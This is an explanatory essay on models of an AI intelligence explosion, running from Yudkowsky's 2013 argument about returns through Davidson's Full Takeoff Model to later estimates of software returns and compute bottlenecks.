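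Another objection is that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees through one-time gains. Language let people accumulate knowledge across generations, and crossing a threshold of abstract thought let some of them learn algebra. If these gains explain most of the human advantage, larger brains and better algorithms may have contributed little, and an AI could not repeat those gains. Yudkowsky replied that every invention is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that there is no reason to expect such gains to run out at the human level. People still cannot copy skills directly from one brain to another, as AIs might. But going from no shared knowledge to a little could matter more than going from a little to almost perfect sharing. Yudkowsky admitted that growth records can hardly settle this, which weakens his use of the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence.

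Physical experiments could also slow an AI down. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still mostly be waiting for telescope time. Yudkowsky answered that most laboratories close at night, so the researchers' thinking must usually be the bottleneck. He contrasted these laboratories with astronomy and particle physics, where researchers schedule every minute on their instruments. By this test, AI research on a fixed stock of hardware looks more like astronomy, since its experiments run on expensive chips that nobody wants to leave idle.

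Yudkowsky accepted that the time needed to build better instruments could slow each round of self-improvement, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. But he expected a very fast thinker to get far more out of existing data. He thought that if an AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (machinery built to atomic precision) would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted many structures accurately since 2020, but no such technology has followed. A far more capable system might make better use of the same predictions.

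### Starting an explosion

Yudkowsky thought Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that a far less capable machine would be too. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by searching through roughly 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers are much cleverer, but had tried far fewer designs in about sixty years of AI research. An AI might fall between the two, making cruder improvements than a computer scientist but many more of them, and using each one to find the next.

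Yudkowsky's upper estimate of what an intelligence explosion would require was an AI equivalent of von Neumann that ran fast and in many copies. He reasoned that if such an AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His median guess was that an explosion would take much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than this upper estimate. He based the guess mostly on ignorance, and allowed that an AI might contribute almost nothing until it could do computer science as well as people. People would then have to do nearly all the work until that point, which is closer to how AI has developed since.

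The size of the returns also affects whether one project would leave the rest behind. If a simple trick made an AI superintelligent in five seconds, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds. Yudkowsky expected returns large enough for a single winner. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, which helped persuade him that Hanson's alternative was "not completely unthinkable".

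### An open problem

Yudkowsky posed the size of the returns as an open problem and did not estimate k for AI. He proposed three steps towards a formal model. Researchers would first write each position in the debate as a set of growth curves that relate investment to results, and state which curves the historical record is supposed to rule out. They would then put the positions into a common format to show which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last and hardest step would be to start with a wide range of possible curves, give more weight to simple ones, update on the historical evidence and calculate probabilities for what an AI would do.

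Yudkowsky thought the whole project might take a doctoral thesis or a funded team, and would at best answer a few yes-or-no questions. He already considered an intelligence explosion highly probable on informal grounds, but early attempts at a model led him to think the likelier answer was "Dunno".

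## Effective compute and returns to software research in Davidson's 2023 model

In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky called for growth curves that relate investment in AI to results. Tom Davidson built a model of that kind, the Full Takeoff Model, in a January 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The model is a simulation that anyone can run online with their own assumptions.

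Davidson weighted each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably make the switch within a year and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson admitted that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. At 5%, AI might have had only a few isolated successes, such as driving, while at 50% it might already have transformed the economy. He valued the first 20% at about $10 trillion a year. His takeoff ends when AI matches human professionals, which is before Good's explosion begins.

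The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a better algorithm lets developers train the same system with half the calculations, effective compute doubles, just as if they had bought twice as many chips. Davidson took this approach from Ajeya Cotra's report Bio Anchors, which used comparisons with biology and trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's best guess for AI that could do every cognitive task was 10³⁶ calculations, while the largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴.

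Davidson then guessed that AI would need 10,000 times less compute to do only 20% of the tasks, though he thought any factor from 10 to 100 million was plausible. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, making it about 90,000-fold. A comparison with human brains implied a much smaller gap. A brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points, so one ten times larger might add 120, if the pattern held that far. Neither comparison is strong evidence, and 10,000 is a compromise between them.

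### How the simulation runs

The simulation repeats four steps:

1. It multiplies software efficiency, calculations per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. This determines the share of tasks that AI can perform, from 20% at 10³² calculations to 100% at 10³⁶.
3. AI takes over those tasks, including tasks in hardware and software research.
4. The additional research improves hardware and software, spending grows, and the next training run is larger.

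Davidson assumed that spending would jump after a "wake-up", when people grasp how much AI is worth. The wake-up happens once AI can automate a few per cent of tasks (he gave 6% in one place and 3% in another). The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips then triples every year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on these chips doubles about every three years.

Davidson modelled research with the semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool of growth economics in which progress depends on research effort and each further gain takes more effort. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about 5 doublings of calculations per dollar, and that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. The software figure is cautious because Davidson followed Bio Anchors in assuming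 that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years for the algorithms that would train human-level AI, while most measurements in particular fields had it doubling every one to two years. Halving the assumed doubling time would raise the software figure from 1.25 to 2.5.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* notes that economists such as Aghion, Jones and Jones had already modelled automation task by task. Davidson thought his version was perhaps most like one Hanson published in 2000. If AI takes over half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. Output rises further if AI does its half in abundance, but the half left to people limits the gain. Davidson's best guess was that the total gain could not exceed eightfold. In general, if people still do a share x of the tasks, the gain lies between 1/x and 1/x³.

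With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research and about 5 if it does. A simple calculation gives nearly the same speedup. Suppose AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to all of them, so that x, the share left to people, falls from 0.8 to 0. At a constant speed of 1, this takes 0.8 units of time. At speed 1/x, it takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times faster. The model contains a gradual form of Yudkowsky's "folding in", in which people still do part of the work.

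Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from ranges he found plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% of takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. (The description of the online version gives a median of 3.6 years.) The compute needed for full automation affected takeoff length the most. When Davidson lowered the median for this parameter from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ calculations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

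Davidson described the model as Yudkowsky's 2013 argument "with quantitative predictions". Its predicted takeoff is slower than the one Yudkowsky expected, which Davidson, in a passage quoted in snewman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, took to be a matter of days or months. But Davidson still expected the step after full automation, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to take less than a year, mainly because of very fast software progress.

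### When software alone can accelerate

Hardware and spending grow throughout the simulation, so its results do not show how far software could get by itself. To isolate the software-only loop, let A be the efficiency of software and R the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves. The returns to software research are r = λ/β. If λ is 1, then r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, which is how Davidson defined it.

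If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, meaning r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls, whereas Yudkowsky's chain reaction dies out when k is below 1.

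Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, or 2^(1/r − 1) times as long if λ is 1. The last column of the table applies this to ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, assuming the first takes one month.

| Returns to software research (λ = 1) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 1.35 | about 53 months |
| r = 1 | 1 | 10 months |
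| r = 1.25 | 0.87 | about 6 months |
| β = 0 (no diminishing returns) | 0.5 | about 2 months |

The bottom row is Yudkowsky's series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months, which holds only if discoveries never get harder. In the other rows, discoveries get harder, and doublings speed up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the research each one requires. At r = 1.25, each doubling takes 74% more research than the last, but the workforce has grown by 100%, so the doubling takes less time. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 169% more research, which exceeds the growth in the workforce, so it takes longer. At Davidson's hardware figure of 5, each doubling takes only 15% more research, the same increase that Bloom and colleagues' chip data imply.

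Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a historical case in which r was above 1. Over the long run, doubling the population more than doubled output, because people invented better farming methods as well as working the land. The extra food supported more people, and on average the next doubling of the population came sooner.

### Davidson's estimate for fixed hardware

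Davidson called accelerating software progress on a fixed stock of hardware a "software-only singularity". The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives it a chance of about 65%. He started with image recognition, where the compute needed to run a system of fixed ability fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, while the number of computer vision researchers grew by about 19% a year. He calculated an r of 2.9 from these figures.

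He then lowered his estimate of r three times. He cut it to 2.2 because research on this problem had probably grown faster than the field as a whole, and to 1.7 because some of the gains were probably one-off, as developers had cared little about efficiency before 2012. Finally, because returns should worsen as software gets closer to its limits, Davidson guessed that r would fall by another third before AI could do all the research, which left it at 1.1. He thought it was also reasonable to expect a fall of a half or two thirds, either of which would put r below 1. He therefore gave efficiency gains alone about a 50% chance of causing acceleration.

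Better software also makes AI more capable, and one more capable researcher may accomplish more than several ordinary ones. In experiments with the board game Hex, a program given ten times as much training compute could play at the same standard with one-fifteenth of the compute during play. Davidson raised his estimate of r to about 3 and his estimate of the chance of acceleration to 85% when he included capability gains.

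Davidson also put Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument into these terms. If the brain's software improved fourfold while brains grew fourfold, and improvements came to need less than twice as much evolutionary effort, then 4^(1/r) is less than 2, so r is greater than 2. He found this fairly unconvincing, because culture may have greatly strengthened natural selection for intelligence.

Davidson lowered the chance to 65% because of two doubts about compute. Researchers need compute for experiments, and some past software progress may have come from adapting programs to bigger computers. On the second point, Davidson cited a chess comparison. Stockfish, a 2021 program, could match the 1998 program Fritz with about 100 times less compute at the older hardware's scale and about 500 times less at the newer scale. By that measure, Stockfish benefited from bigger machines. But it led by about 1,000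 rating points at the older scale and about 800 at the newer one, so Davidson considered the result ambiguous.

If acceleration did start, Davidson expected it to continue until software had become 100 to 1,000 times as efficient, though he wrote that he did not trust any of his evidence about how long it would last. He reached the 65% in a series of steps, starting with a number taken directly from data and relying on guesses after that.

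Progress could still be rapid with r below 1, because full automation would suddenly increase research effort. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the fastest doubling took a week, software would improve another 16-fold in the following 30 weeks.

### Later estimates of the returns

In 2025 Davidson and colleagues took the software loop out of the larger model and studied it separately. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, focused on estimating r and argued that a software intelligence explosion was plausible. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled in more detail how much full automation initially speeds up research and how far software is from its limits. They estimated a 60% chance that the explosion would compress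 more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year. Both studies draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence on r.

Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1.

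Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. The speed-up depends on λ as well as r. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although they warn that researchers may duplicate one another's work. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years.

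Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers, which could bias r in either direction. Their data also come from years when compute was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

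### Compute for experiments

The condition r > 1 assumes that more researchers always means more research. With a fixed stock of chips, though, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when this bottleneck would stop an explosion. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers' labour can replace compute.

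If σ is greater than 1, labour can replace compute well enough that the condition is still r > 1. If σ is 1, the condition is stricter. For example, r has to exceed 2 when labour and compute have equal weight in research. If σ is less than 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort however many researchers there are. Growth could then keep accelerating only if discoveries got easier as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that discoveries would get easier, because a constant team of human researchers could then also produce an explosion.

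They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they treated compute itself as the input to research, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an explosion. They got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. That would mean additional labour achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

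The data are too weak to decide between these results. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant over time, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

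Davidson had considered the objection in 2023 and replied that if software becomes twice as efficient, each experiment needs half the compute. A fixed stock of chips is then enough as long as each doubling of efficiency needs no more than twice as many experiments as the last. This argument works best when researchers are reducing the compute needed to run systems of fixed ability. If they are building more capable systems, the experiments may get larger too. In Whitfill and Wu's version with large experiments, better algorithms do not help, because they increase the effective size of the company's largest models as much as they increase its effective research compute.

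A better reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. They already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will perform, and AI researchers might do this better or abandon unpromising runs sooner. But Whitfill and Wu show that even if experiments a thousandth of the full size were just as informative, the conditions for an explosion would stay the same. A fixed advantage is not enough, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. Chan and colleagues say that more data are needed to settle whether compute would be a bottleneck. Davidson's own view was that a shortage of experiments probably would not stop acceleration at first but might after about a 100-fold improvement.

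### Full automation

The derivation also assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still had to do 10% of the tasks, Davidson's formula would limit research output to 1,000 times what people could produce alone, however many AI researchers there were. That would still allow a great deal of acceleration, but the limit depends on his guess about how much the remaining human tasks would slow the rest. Snewman, a software engineer, suspects that these tasks would be the most sophisticated ones and that only senior researchers could do them, so most of the people whom AI replaced could not help.

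Automation has advanced quickly since 2023. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work without close supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August. But current systems still need human help with some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some research debugging tasks that take experienced people hours or days.
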